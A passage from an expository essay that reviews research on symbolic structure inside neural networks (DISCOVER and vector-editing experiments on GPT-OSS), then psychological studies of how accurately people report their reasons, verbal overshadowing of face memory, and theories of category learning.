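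For this, the researchers used roles specific to each task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list x". They also assumed that the vector for each word contains information about all the words before it. Equations in which each vector contained information only about its own word did worse.

### Editing the vectors

If a representation really is a sum of filler-role pairs, it should be possible to take one pair out and put another in. For a network that has read Q M Z, the edit would be

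vector for Q M Z − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third)

and the network should then behave as if it had read Q M U. The edit changes every number in the vector by a calculated amount, so it doesn't require the third letter to have a place of its own.

In the letter networks these edits worked almost every time. In GPT-OSS the researchers tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and on average 90.3% produced the intended answer. Some examples:

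| Edit to GPT-OSS's vectors | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change one number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

In the arithmetic problem −2 + 3 × −4, changing the stored 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Most of the examples McCoy and colleagues describe in their main text worked better than average, so some of the other edits must have worked less well.

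An edit that moves an adjective could succeed merely by changing its place in the word order. To test this, the researchers compared two sentences:

- The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, the goal was to move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, so that it described the librarian. The word order changes in the same way, but the grammar changes differently, because the librarian is the object of the first sentence and part of a prepositional phrase in the second. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. With prepositional phrases, swapped edits succeeded at most 7% of the time. The results were less clear with relative clauses, where swapped edits still worked in 39% and 61% of cases in one comparison. So GPT-OSS appears to store grammatical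 position, but word order may still explain some of the success.

### Combinations the equation has not seen

A close fit alone does not show that a network binds fillers to roles, because the network might have an unrelated vector for every pair, as in the "cats as subject" repair. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this by building a network with a random vector for each pair of letter and position. DISCOVER fitted it well, even though the network had no systematic binding.

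The two cases predict different results when the equation is tested on a new pair. Suppose the researchers train it on lists that never have a C in third place, then test it on one that does. If the network binds systematically, the equation can combine what it has learned about C with what it has learned about third place. Otherwise, its training gives it no information about that pair. Even the best possible guess at how to match three remaining letters to three empty places would be right only one time in six.

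On this test the equation failed completely for the network with random vectors. It did far better than guessing for most of the trained networks, which is the best evidence in the study that they bind. Two exceptions were the interleaving Transformer (a Transformer is the network design behind most language models) and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. In the preliminary runs that the researchers used to choose settings, with two unseen pairs per problem, the equation was right 43% of the time in arithmetic, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 94% of the time for syllogisms and 100% for the other four tasks.

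In the same arithmetic task, editing a number worked 97.8% of the time even though the equation failed to generalise. Successful edits therefore don't prove systematic binding either, at least when the equation was fitted to the pairs involved. The failure may be due to a lack of examples, since arithmetic problems contain so few different numbers.

In some settings the equation passed these tests only when the researchers trained it with a penalty that discourages it from learning a separate vector for every pair. Several of the letter networks and GPT-OSS's three sentence-rewriting tasks did not need the penalty, because accuracy on new pairs was already about 100%. But for the full-stop vectors of Gemma, Llama and OLMo, accuracy on new pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The result still holds, because the penalty cannot create regularities that the vectors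 lack. However, a failure on new pairs can come from how researchers train the equation rather than from the network.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, by Zhang (2026), who like McCoy works at Yale, applies the same equation to earlier research. Word sums like the one for "queen", linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching (copying internal values from one run of a model into another) can all be derived from the equation. Versions of these methods built from it performed about as well as the standard ones. These results make the hypothesis more attractive because it would account for several separate findings, but they are weaker evidence than the tests on new pairs.

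### Approximate symbols

A good fit also doesn't show exactly which roles a network uses. A network that counts positions only from the left would fit the two-ended scheme perfectly, because that scheme counts positions from both ends. McCoy and colleagues accept this limitation because they wanted to find out whether networks use tensor products at all.

They prefer a middle position to concluding that Fodor and Pylyshyn were right. Smolensky took this position in 1988 under the name *limitivism*, which holds that networks come close to being symbol systems but never quite are. The 90.3% success rate fits this view, since edits to a true symbol system would always work. They also point out that the extra network reconstructed 71% of the complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's own full-stop vectors at the middle layer, but 96% from the equation's versions. The extra network had never trained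 on the equation's vectors, so they reason that it must have learned to rely on a symbolic structure that the real vectors contain in a noisy form.

That reading seems reasonable, but "noisy" may be misleading. A language model is trained to predict the next word, and whatever the equation removes may help with that even if it makes the sentence harder to reconstruct. McCoy and colleagues similarly suggest that the departures from exact symbols may help networks combine strict structure with the fuzzier, statistical side of language.

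The study also provides little evidence about how systematically networks behave, because the researchers withheld combinations only from the equation, not from the networks. A network could have well-organised vectors for all the combinations in its training data and still fail on new ones, like the networks that failed on "hedgehog".

### Another meaning of "symbol"

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) also reports that symbols emerge in neural networks. It defines a symbol as a group of input parts that affect the output together.

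They pick about ten parts of an input, such as ten phrases in a prompt or ten patches of a photograph, and mask them in every possible combination. Ten parts give 1,024 versions, and for each one they record a score for how strongly the network favours a particular answer. They then fit a formula made of AND and OR terms to these scores. An AND term for "central" and "bank" adds a fixed amount to the score whenever both words are visible, while an OR term adds its amount whenever at least one of them is.

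With ten parts there are 2,048 possible terms, and on average 10 to 79 of them had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. The 100 strongest terms reproduced the networks' scores almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be an exact match). Many of the terms also recurred. For a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, 100 common terms covered 83% of the noticeable terms in an average photograph.

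The procedure favours short formulas because it minimises the total size of the effects while keeping the error small. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the formulas could still have come out longer. They also derive a limit on the number of noticeable terms that holds if the average score rises steadily and smoothly as more parts become visible. Their proof does not depend on the design of the network, so they expect similar patterns in other black-box systems.

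This generality makes the word "symbolic" harder to justify. A program that just added up one weight per visible word would need only ten terms. Its formula would be very short, but few people would call such a program a symbolic system.

The terms also lack most of what makes a symbol useful in MYCIN or a syntax tree. Each formula describes one input. Its terms do not combine into larger structures, and they show which parts of the input count together but not what role each part plays, such as "subject" or "object". Zhang and colleagues describe the terms as a lens for interpreting the network, and say the formula is not fully equivalent to what the network computes. Their results concern the relation between inputs and outputs, so they neither confirm nor contradict what DISCOVER finds in the vectors.

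### What behaviour no longer proves

People combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has said before and learn from a few examples. Researchers long treated these abilities as strong evidence that the human mind works with symbols. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this evidence is no longer strong because neural networks now do much the same. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generates have a grammatical structure that does not appear in its training data. Later models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes.

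Griffiths and colleagues use a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves (the *computational* level) from the representations and processes it uses to solve it (the *algorithmic* level) and the physical machinery that runs them. They think symbolic systems remain useful at the computational level. Language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems, and networks show abilities in them after training on data that such systems generated. But a system can solve a symbolic problem well without using symbols.

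The argument depends on networks not using symbols internally, which DISCOVER questions. If networks that behave as if they had symbols turn out to contain approximate ones, the old inference from behaviour to symbols becomes somewhat more plausible again. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this, saying that the case for symbols at the algorithmic level now needs new kinds of evidence or a better understanding of how networks implement symbolic systems. McCoy is an author of both papers, and the newer one concludes that symbols do matter in the networks' internal processing.

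### Structure that people cannot read

The vector [14, 7] encodes the letters C and A in a regular way, though few people would guess it. Another part of the network can recover the letters by undoing the stretching and shifting with simple arithmetic. A network can therefore contain symbolic structure that people can't read.

DISCOVER narrows the gap by naming the parts of the representation, but the researchers supply the names. If a network used a role that nobody had thought of, the equation would fit badly without revealing what the role was. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks for which a short program could give every answer, so they had a good idea of what to look for. An earlier version of their method finds roles by itself, though a person would still have to work out what those roles mean.

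The equation is also very large. For the Python task it has 3,771 roles. Each filler vector in the GPT-OSS experiments has 100 numbers and each role vector has 50, so their tensor product has 5,000. W maps these to a vector of 2,880 numbers, so W alone contains 14.4 million, and each of the 25 layers has its own W. A reader can understand the equation's form but could never check it by hand.

Even if the equation is accurate, it describes only how the network stores its input. For "cats chase dogs", it shows that the network stores "cats" as the subject, which a reader of the sentence would expect. McCoy and colleagues leave open how networks produce these vectors and how later steps use them, and compare their work to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow. In the loan example, a similar equation might show that the bank's model stores the applicant's postcode separately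 from her income. To find out whether the postcode lowered her score, someone would still have to change the postcode and run the model again.

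## What people can report about their own judgements

Psychologists can test people's reported reasons much as the bank could test its loan model. They show two groups material that differs in one detail, compare the groups' judgements, and ask participants whether the detail influenced them. Such studies have found that people sometimes report their reasons very inaccurately and sometimes very accurately.

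### Fluent answers to "why?"

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) started by distinguishing the product of a mental process from the process itself. A man asked for his mother's maiden name can give it at once, but if asked how he found it, he can usually say only that it came to him. Asking him how much he relied on converging parallel lines to judge a distance would be just as pointless.

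People can't say how they perceive or remember something, but they answer easily when asked why they like a person or took a job. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can observe the process any better in these cases. They proposed that people instead work out what would plausibly cause such a response, using theories they largely share with others in their culture. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have considered why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly dislikes was there.

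On this account, people answer from common theories about behaviour, not from anything like MYCIN's history tree. Their answers can still be true, because these theories are often right. When an answer is wrong, it is usually because a reasonable theory doesn't apply to that case.

### Stockings and job applicants

In the best-known study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when asked about it directly.

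Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers look at every pair before choosing, which favours the last one they see. Unlike knit, sheerness or weave, position on the table doesn't seem like a good reason to prefer a pair of stockings.

People also said that things had influenced them when they had not. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the scene more moving. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect.

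If someone who was never in a situation gives the same reasons as someone who was, the second person's reasons need not come from looking inward. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving participants a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, including whether the file described her as attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each rating. Observers never saw the file and only answered general questions, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

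| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none. Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that both groups did well because the culture has fairly clear rules about what indicates intelligence. They proposed counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

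Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about which details would matter were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the studies could not show that people's reports are never accurate.

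### Objections to the test

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), objecting among other things that the experimenters asked people about effects that the design prevented them from seeing. The position effect is a pattern across 52 choices, and each shopper saw only her own. Even if position had no effect, about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the right-most pair, so some of those who denied its influence may have been correct, though the choices were too lopsided for all of them to have been.

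Smith and Miller also thought the statistical tests were unsuitable. The job-applicant study shows why some of the figures are weak evidence. Each correlation compares group averages for only five details. If we treat the five as a sample, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. It therefore can't show that participants had no idea what influenced them, and averages could hide individuals who did know. The match between participants and observers is harder to dismiss because it appears in all four ratings.

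Their other complaint was that the theory is hard to falsify, since it is unclear what counts as a process. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson said he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson replied that the uncle's name was only an intermediate result. But if every step a person reports correctly counts as a result, no report could ever reveal a process. The psychologist Peter White made a similar criticism in 1987, writing that nobody had yet drawn a valid distinction between process and product. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) quote his criticism at length in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*.

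Smith and Miller concluded that researchers should ask when people have access to their mental processes instead of whether they do. This seems right, and much of the later evidence is more useful for answering their question than the original one.

The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection differently, arguing that sceptics have made two mistakes about the stocking case. First, they expect people to be able to introspect the psychological causes of a decision, when the proper target is the decision process itself. Second, they equate introspection with other mechanisms, such as reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. On this view, a shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings and settling on a pair without knowing that their position had affected her choice. Her mistake about the cause would then be a failed inference and would not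 count as evidence against introspection.

The distinction may be enough to defend introspection, but it doesn't make her explanation more faithful. Someone who asks why she chose that pair wants to know what caused the choice, and she gave the wrong cause.

### Thinking aloud

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, the same Simon who proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, thought that what people can report depends on how researchers ask. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and a later book, they argued that people should say what they are thinking while they work but not explain it, because explaining invites them to theorise about themselves. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, quotes them as also accepting reports given immediately after a short task, while much of the information is still in short-term memory.

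According to their theory, people can speak a thought aloud without disturbing it only if it is in short-term memory and already in words, as when someone silently repeats a number. A person solving a visual puzzle has to translate images into words first, and automatic processes may leave nothing in memory to report. So even these defenders of verbal reports did not expect to learn much by asking people how they recognise a face.

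Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested the theory on 24 students. Each student did four kinds of problem, sometimes silently, sometimes thinking aloud, and sometimes reporting their thoughts afterwards. Thinking aloud reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three-digit numbers in their heads, which fits the theory because talking competes with remembering partial sums. But thinking aloud also raised accuracy by 20 points when students chose the better of two gambles, a task on which the theory predicted no change. It made no significant difference on word puzzles or visual pattern puzzles. Reports given afterwards contained substantial forgetting or invention in all four tasks, at least when compared with the think-aloud reports.

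Thinking aloud is therefore a better record of conscious steps than a later explanation, but it can change the thinking it records and may leave out a great deal. Hurlburt had people describe whatever was in their minds when a beeper sounded, and they sometimes needed 30 minutes to describe one second. They often reported having images and words in mind at the same time, which is hard to convey in a single stream of speech. Experiments on describing faces show that putting a perception into words can also impair memory of it.

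### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking study shows that people left out one influence, but nobody knows what a true account of each shopper's choice would have been. Johansson and colleagues wanted to compare ordinary reasons with ones that were certainly wrong.

Researchers showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. In the first experiments, published in 2005, participants detected at most 26% of the switches. Most of the time they explained a choice they had not made, an effect the researchers call *choice blindness*.

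Some of the reasons participants gave could not have come from their original choice. One said he had chosen the woman because he loved blondes, when he had actually picked the dark-haired one. Other reasons also matched the substituted face well, so Johansson and colleagues thought it was a strain to interpret participants as simply repeating the reasons for their real choice.

In a later experiment, researchers collected more of these reasons. Eighty people each saw 15 pairs of faces, with each pair shown for four seconds. The researchers asked for an explanation on six trials and switched the photograph on three of them. Participants detected 27.5% of the switches. After removing the detected switches and a few unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of switched ones. They had expected huge differences between the two sets of explanations.

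They compared the transcripts on more than 30 measures, including pauses, laughter, expressions of doubt and signs of lying. For answers of about 20 words, they found no significant difference on any measure. When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, explanations of real choices contained slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). Neither difference appeared in the earlier set of explanations, and neither would remain significant after the usual correction for so many comparisons. Using the same methods, they found more than twenty differences between men's and women's answers.

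The result shows that a listener can't rely on a fluent, detailed answer as a sign that the reason is faithful. It doesn't show that people also invent the reasons for their real choices, because most of these measures concern how people talk, and a true reason can sound just like an invented one. Even for deliberate lies, the specialised software that Johansson and colleagues cite could tell true statements from false ones only about 60–65% of the time.

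James Moore and Patrick Haggard, who study the experience of controlling one's actions, urged caution in a commentary. They thought the trick created an unusual situation in which inventing a reason was easier than accepting that one's action had gone wrong. The choice also mattered little to the participants, and some may have suspected a switch but not wanted to say so. Moore and Haggard suggested repeating the experiment with moral decisions. They also distinguished knowing that one has acted from knowing why. They thought people usually know what they are doing but can more easily revise their reasons afterwards, because they work out those reasons in much the same way as they make sense of outside events.

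In their reply, Johansson and colleagues reported that many of their nearly 500 participants had been utterly surprised to learn about the switches. In the 2005 study, 84% of the participants who reported no switches said, when asked, that they would have noticed one. This makes it less likely that participants were hiding their suspicions. The researchers had also switched jams and teas at a supermarket tasting stand, where shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed less than half the time. The effect therefore also occurs outside the laboratory, but a choice of jam matters much less than a moral decision. Johansson and colleagues accepted that their evidence covered only some kinds of decision.

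### Choosing between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues obtained much better reports in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). In five studies with 1,144 people, they compared what participants said about their choices with computational models fitted to those choices. In the first two studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, described in a table by the same nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, they reported how much each attribute had counted and which method they had used to combine the attributes.

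In the fullest of the models, a person gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by how well the home does on that attribute, and adds up the results. Take a person who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and suppose the two homes have these scores, which are made up for illustration:

- Home A has 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.695
- Home B has 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.555

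This person picks Home A. Someone who counts both attributes equally would get 1.0 for A and 1.4 for B, and would pick B. Other shortcuts are to look at a single attribute or to note only which home is better on each attribute. These methods produce different patterns over 100 choices, which the researchers used to estimate each person's weights and method. Only 40% of participants used the full model. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they probably underestimated how accurate people were.

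The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a third study, in which people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method, which between 35% and 47% identified correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

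Morris and colleagues also used observers, as Nisbett and Wilson had. Each observer saw all the choices of one participant and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights and method. The participants earned no such bonus but were still more accurate, with an average correlation higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. These reports count as evidence of awareness by the standard Nisbett and Wilson proposed.

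This doesn't prove that people observed their own decision process. A participant might already know that she hates small homes and infer that size mattered. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for such cases and attributed them to private facts about oneself. Morris and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely to account for the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in age and similar respects. Morris and colleagues agree that the question remains open. For someone who wants to know why a home was chosen, though, the accuracy of the answer matters more than its source.

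The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the home studies to 147 people who work on decision-making, who predicted on average a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, the highest prediction. The specialists' average prediction for the method, 36% correct, was almost exactly right.

### When to believe a reported reason

The stocking and home studies asked about different influences, so both can be right. Nisbett and Wilson asked about position, which few shoppers would think of as a reason. Morris and colleagues gave people a table of reasons and asked how much each had counted, and their models considered only those nine attributes. A participant who tended to choose the home on the right could therefore report all nine weights perfectly without noticing that tendency. Morris and colleagues suggest testing whether people can report the effects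 of subtle visual cues.

People seem to report their reasons most accurately when a few named attributes drive the choice and they weigh them deliberately. The home studies favoured this kind of choice by making participants wait seven seconds before each answer and telling them to pay attention to how they were choosing. Most real choices do not come with a table of attributes, and Morris and colleagues expect people to be less aware of less explicit influences. None of these studies varied the number of attributes or removed their names, so the importance of these conditions is inferred from comparing very different experiments. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate.

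Training can help too, because it gives people explicit rules to report. Nisbett and Wilson noted that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, at least roughly, how they weighed test scores or company figures. They doubted that this required introspection, since the same people might have listed the same weights before seeing any cases. They suggested asking a stockbroker to predict a colleague's weights too, to see whether he described his own more accurately.

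People are more likely to reconstruct a reason when the real cause is hard to notice or seems too trivial. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked an overheated room. This gets worse with time, because people forget details and fill the gaps with common explanations for such behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to overlook posture, gaze and tone of voice when explaining why they like someone. Few words exist for these cues, so people remember more of what the other person said and give that as the reason.

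### Errors and the form of explanations

That last point is the closest this research comes to explaining why people give symbolic explanations. If people search their memory for a reason and what they find is mostly in words, they are more likely to cite a cause that has a name. Shared theories of behaviour also favour named causes, since people learn many of these theories from what others say. This would explain why someone cites a sheer weave or a friendly remark when the real cause was a position on a table or a tone of voice.

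However, it better explains which reasons people give than why they give reasons in symbols at all. The accurate reports about homes were just as symbolic as the mistaken ones about stockings, because participants rated named attributes and chose between described methods. So the symbolic form can't simply be a by-product of people not knowing their real reasons.

These experiments also didn't let people choose how to explain themselves. In the face studies, participants had a photograph in front of them and could have pointed to the eyes or the mouth, but Johansson and colleagues asked them to state their reasons and analysed the words. The transcripts therefore can't show whether pointing would have come more naturally.

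## What is lost when a perceptual judgement is put into words

Police who want a witness to recognise a robber usually also ask the witness to describe him. The description may leave out most of what the witness saw. Polanyi said that people's descriptions of their acquaintances would fit millions of others. Giving the description might also make the witness worse at recognising the face. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, mostly with photographs of strangers.

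### The robbery video

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some wrote a description of the robber while the others listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick him out of a lineup of eight photographs. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to choose correctly. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this *verbal overshadowing*.

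The result was surprising because going over something usually helps people remember it. Later studies found smaller effects, and journals seemed to have favoured positive results. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, using the original video and photographs and following plans they had registered in advance. This time the description lowered correct choices by only 4 points.

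However, the organisers had accidentally swapped two tasks. Participants wrote their descriptions straight after the video and then spent 20 minutes on a crossword, whereas in the 1990 experiment the 20-minute task came first. One laboratory noticed the mistake before anyone had analysed the data, and 22 of the laboratories repeated the experiment in the original order.

| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Fall in correct choices (95% interval) |
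|---|---|---|
| Video, description, crossword, lineup | 31 | 4.0 points (0.9 to 7.2) |
| Video, crossword, description, lineup | 22 | 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5) |

In the first round, no single laboratory's result was clearly different from zero, and the effect appeared only when the researchers pooled the data. In the second round, all 22 laboratories found an effect in the same direction.

Moving the crossword changes both the delay between the crime and the description and the delay between the description and the lineup, so we can't tell from the replication which one matters. If overshadowing happens only when the lineup immediately follows the description, it will rarely affect real cases, because police seldom hold a lineup that soon. But if it depends on a gap between the crime and the description, it could affect most witnesses.

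### Why describing a face might hurt

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler proposed that the witness writes an incomplete or partly wrong description, which then distorts the visual memory. A 2001 experiment supported this explanation, finding more overshadowing when people were pressed to write as much as they could and less when they were warned not to guess.

Schooler later preferred a different explanation: the visual memory survives, but the witness stops using it properly. People normally recognise a face as a whole. Describing it makes them go through the eyes, nose and mouth one by one, and they may still be doing this when they see the lineup. This would explain why describing somebody else's face, such as a parent's, can also make people worse at recognising the target. It also fits several studies in which the accuracy of the description did not predict who would choose correctly. *Verbal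 overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!* reports overshadowing in both children and adults, and likewise found no link between what they wrote and whether they chose correctly.

The third possibility is that describing a face just makes people more reluctant to choose anyone. The robbery experiments can't rule this out because the robber was in every lineup, so a cautious witness who answered "not present" was always wrong. Among people who made a mistake in the replication, those who had described the robber were more likely than the others to have said he wasn't there rather than picked a wrong face.

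To separate caution from poor memory, researchers also need lineups without the culprit. In *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022) showed 2,000 people a video of a man stealing a handbag and left him out of half the lineups. Among participants aged 18 to 30, describing the thief reduced correct choices from 60% to 44%, but it also reduced the estimated rate of picking an innocent suspect from 5.6% to 3.1%. People over 60 showed the same pattern. Neither group became significantly worse at telling the thief from innocent people, so Holdstock and colleagues attributed the effect to caution.

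The question is still open, because measured ability was somewhat lower after a description in both age groups, and there may have been a loss too small for the experiment to confirm. An earlier study by Wilson and colleagues, with the same order of tasks, found a significant loss. In that study, people who wrote straight after the video mentioned more features that could single out the culprit, while those who waited 20 minutes mentioned more that applied to everyone in the lineup, which may explain why timing matters.

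### A network that describes faces

Hatano, Ueno and colleagues (2015), in *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, built a neural network to test whether interference alone could produce these results. They made 64 simple faces by combining four kinds of eyes, four noses and four mouths. The network had only two labels for each feature. "Drooping", for example, covered both big and small drooping eyes. The labels allow eight descriptions, so even an accurate one fits eight faces.

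The network connected pictures and labels through the same 20 hidden units. The researchers trained it on half of the faces to sharpen blurred pictures, label pictures, and produce pictures from labels. It could never fully learn the last task, because the same labels can fit more than one face.

To imitate a witness giving a description, the researchers switched on three labels, let the activity spread through the network, and then presented a blurred face. Without the labels, the network could distinguish a trained face with small drooping eyes from an untrained one with big drooping eyes. With the labels on, the hidden units settled close to the pattern for the trained face and stayed there when the researchers presented the untrained face, and the network produced a picture of the wrong person.

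Hatano and colleagues also tested whether the network's responses distinguished trained faces from new ones. Accuracy was 65% without labels and 50%, no better than guessing, with labels that fitted both the trained and the new faces. Labels that fitted only the trained faces did not reduce accuracy. Labels for an irrelevant face also reduced it to 50%, although supporters of the second explanation had cited this effect as evidence against interference.

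The model may also explain why accurate descriptions don't reliably go with accurate recognition:

| Features the labels got right in trained faces | Features they happened to get right in new faces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 50% |
| 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 54% |
| 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 62% |

The least accurate description did the least damage because it didn't fit the new faces at all. Researchers who compare descriptions only with the culprit's face would miss this.

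So interference could produce the effects that seemed to contradict it, but the network doesn't show that this happens in people. After a description, the network's typical mistake was to treat a new face as familiar. Hatano and colleagues believed that human witnesses make the same mistake, but in the large replication participants' errors shifted towards answering "not present". The network was also trained on each familiar face thousands of times, while participants in the replication saw the robber in a single 44-second video.

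### Matching faces by talking

*Let's talk about faces* (Tyler, Towler and colleagues, 2022) tested how much words leave out when nobody has to remember anything. Fifty-one pairs of students sat on opposite sides of a screen. Each student saw one photograph, and the two had to work out by talking whether their photographs showed the same person. The students also did a similar test alone, with both photographs in front of them.

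| | Talking in pairs | Seeing both photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 72.5% correct | 81.3% correct |
| Same person | 87.1% | 85.7% |
| Different people | 57.8% | 77.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the pairs still communicated much of the information. Accuracy fell only for photographs of different people, which the pairs too often judged to show the same person. They answered "same" on about 65% of trials, compared with 54% when students could see both photographs. The photographs actually showed the same person on half of the trials.

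Tyler and colleagues suggest that when one student described a feature, the other tended to agree that their own photograph had it too. But the bias could also arise without this tendency, because two honest students' descriptions will match if "thick eyebrows" and "straight nose" are true of both faces. Hatano's network had the same problem with its labels.

The pairs discussed about six features per trial, most often eyebrows and hair. Neither the features they mentioned nor remarks about attractiveness or personality predicted who did well. However, scores on the talking test were very inconsistent, so it could easily have missed such a relationship. The photographs were all studio portraits taken only minutes apart, and descriptions would probably work less well if the person had aged or had a haircut between photographs.

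### Categories that fit a sentence and categories that don't

Faces differ in so many ways that it is hard to say exactly what a description leaves out. Psychologists who study how people learn categories use much simpler material, such as lines that vary only in length and angle. A participant sees one line at a time, assigns it to category A or B, and learns whether the answer was right.

In a *rule-based* task, a short sentence such as "long lines are A" states the boundary between the categories. In an *information-integration* task, the participant has to combine both dimensions. Suppose a line belongs to A whenever ten times its length in centimetres is greater than its angle in degrees:

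- A 6 cm line at 40° is A, because 60 is greater than 40.
- A 6 cm line at 75° is B.
- A 3 cm line at 20° is A, although it is shorter than the line in B.

The formula is easy to write down, but it uses centimetres, degrees and a conversion factor of ten, none of which people perceive when they look at a line. The nearest everyday sentence would be "A lines are longer than they are steep", which is meaningless because length and steepness have no common unit. With enough practice, people can still sort such lines well above chance.

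They could offer a simpler rule as an explanation. If the lines are spread evenly between 0 and 9 cm and between 0° and 90°, "lines over 4.5 cm are A" is right 75% of the time, so for someone who sorted perfectly, this explanation would have a fidelity of 75%. Fidelity rises to about 92% with a longer rule, in which lines under 3 cm are A if their angle is below 15°, lines from 3 to 6 cm if it is below 45°, and longer lines if it is below 75°. But few people would discover this rule by practising or remember it while sorting. More clauses would bring the rule closer to the true boundary but make the explanation even longer.

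### One learning system or two

In 1998 Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed a theory called COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), in which people learn these two kinds of category with different brain systems. The verbal system tries out rules that a person can state and keeps the current one in working memory. The implicit system gradually connects regions of the perceptual space, such as "about this long and about this steep", with a response. It learns from a reward signal that must arrive soon after the response. The two systems compete to control each response, and people start with a bias towards the verbal one.

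COVIS predicts that different obstacles will disrupt learning in different tasks. In 2003 Todd Maddox, Ashby and Corey Bohil delayed feedback by a few seconds, which hurt information-integration learning but not rule-based learning. In 2006 Dagmar Zeithamova and Maddox gave participants a memory task to do while learning, which hurt rule-based learning more than information-integration learning.

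Critics think a single system can explain such results. In the model favoured by Robert Nosofsky and John Kruschke, people remember examples and assign each new line to the category whose examples it most resembles. They can also learn to give one dimension more weight. A rule about length requires them to ignore angle, which is harder when they are busy with something else. The task that depends on both length and angle is disrupted less because they don't need to ignore either.

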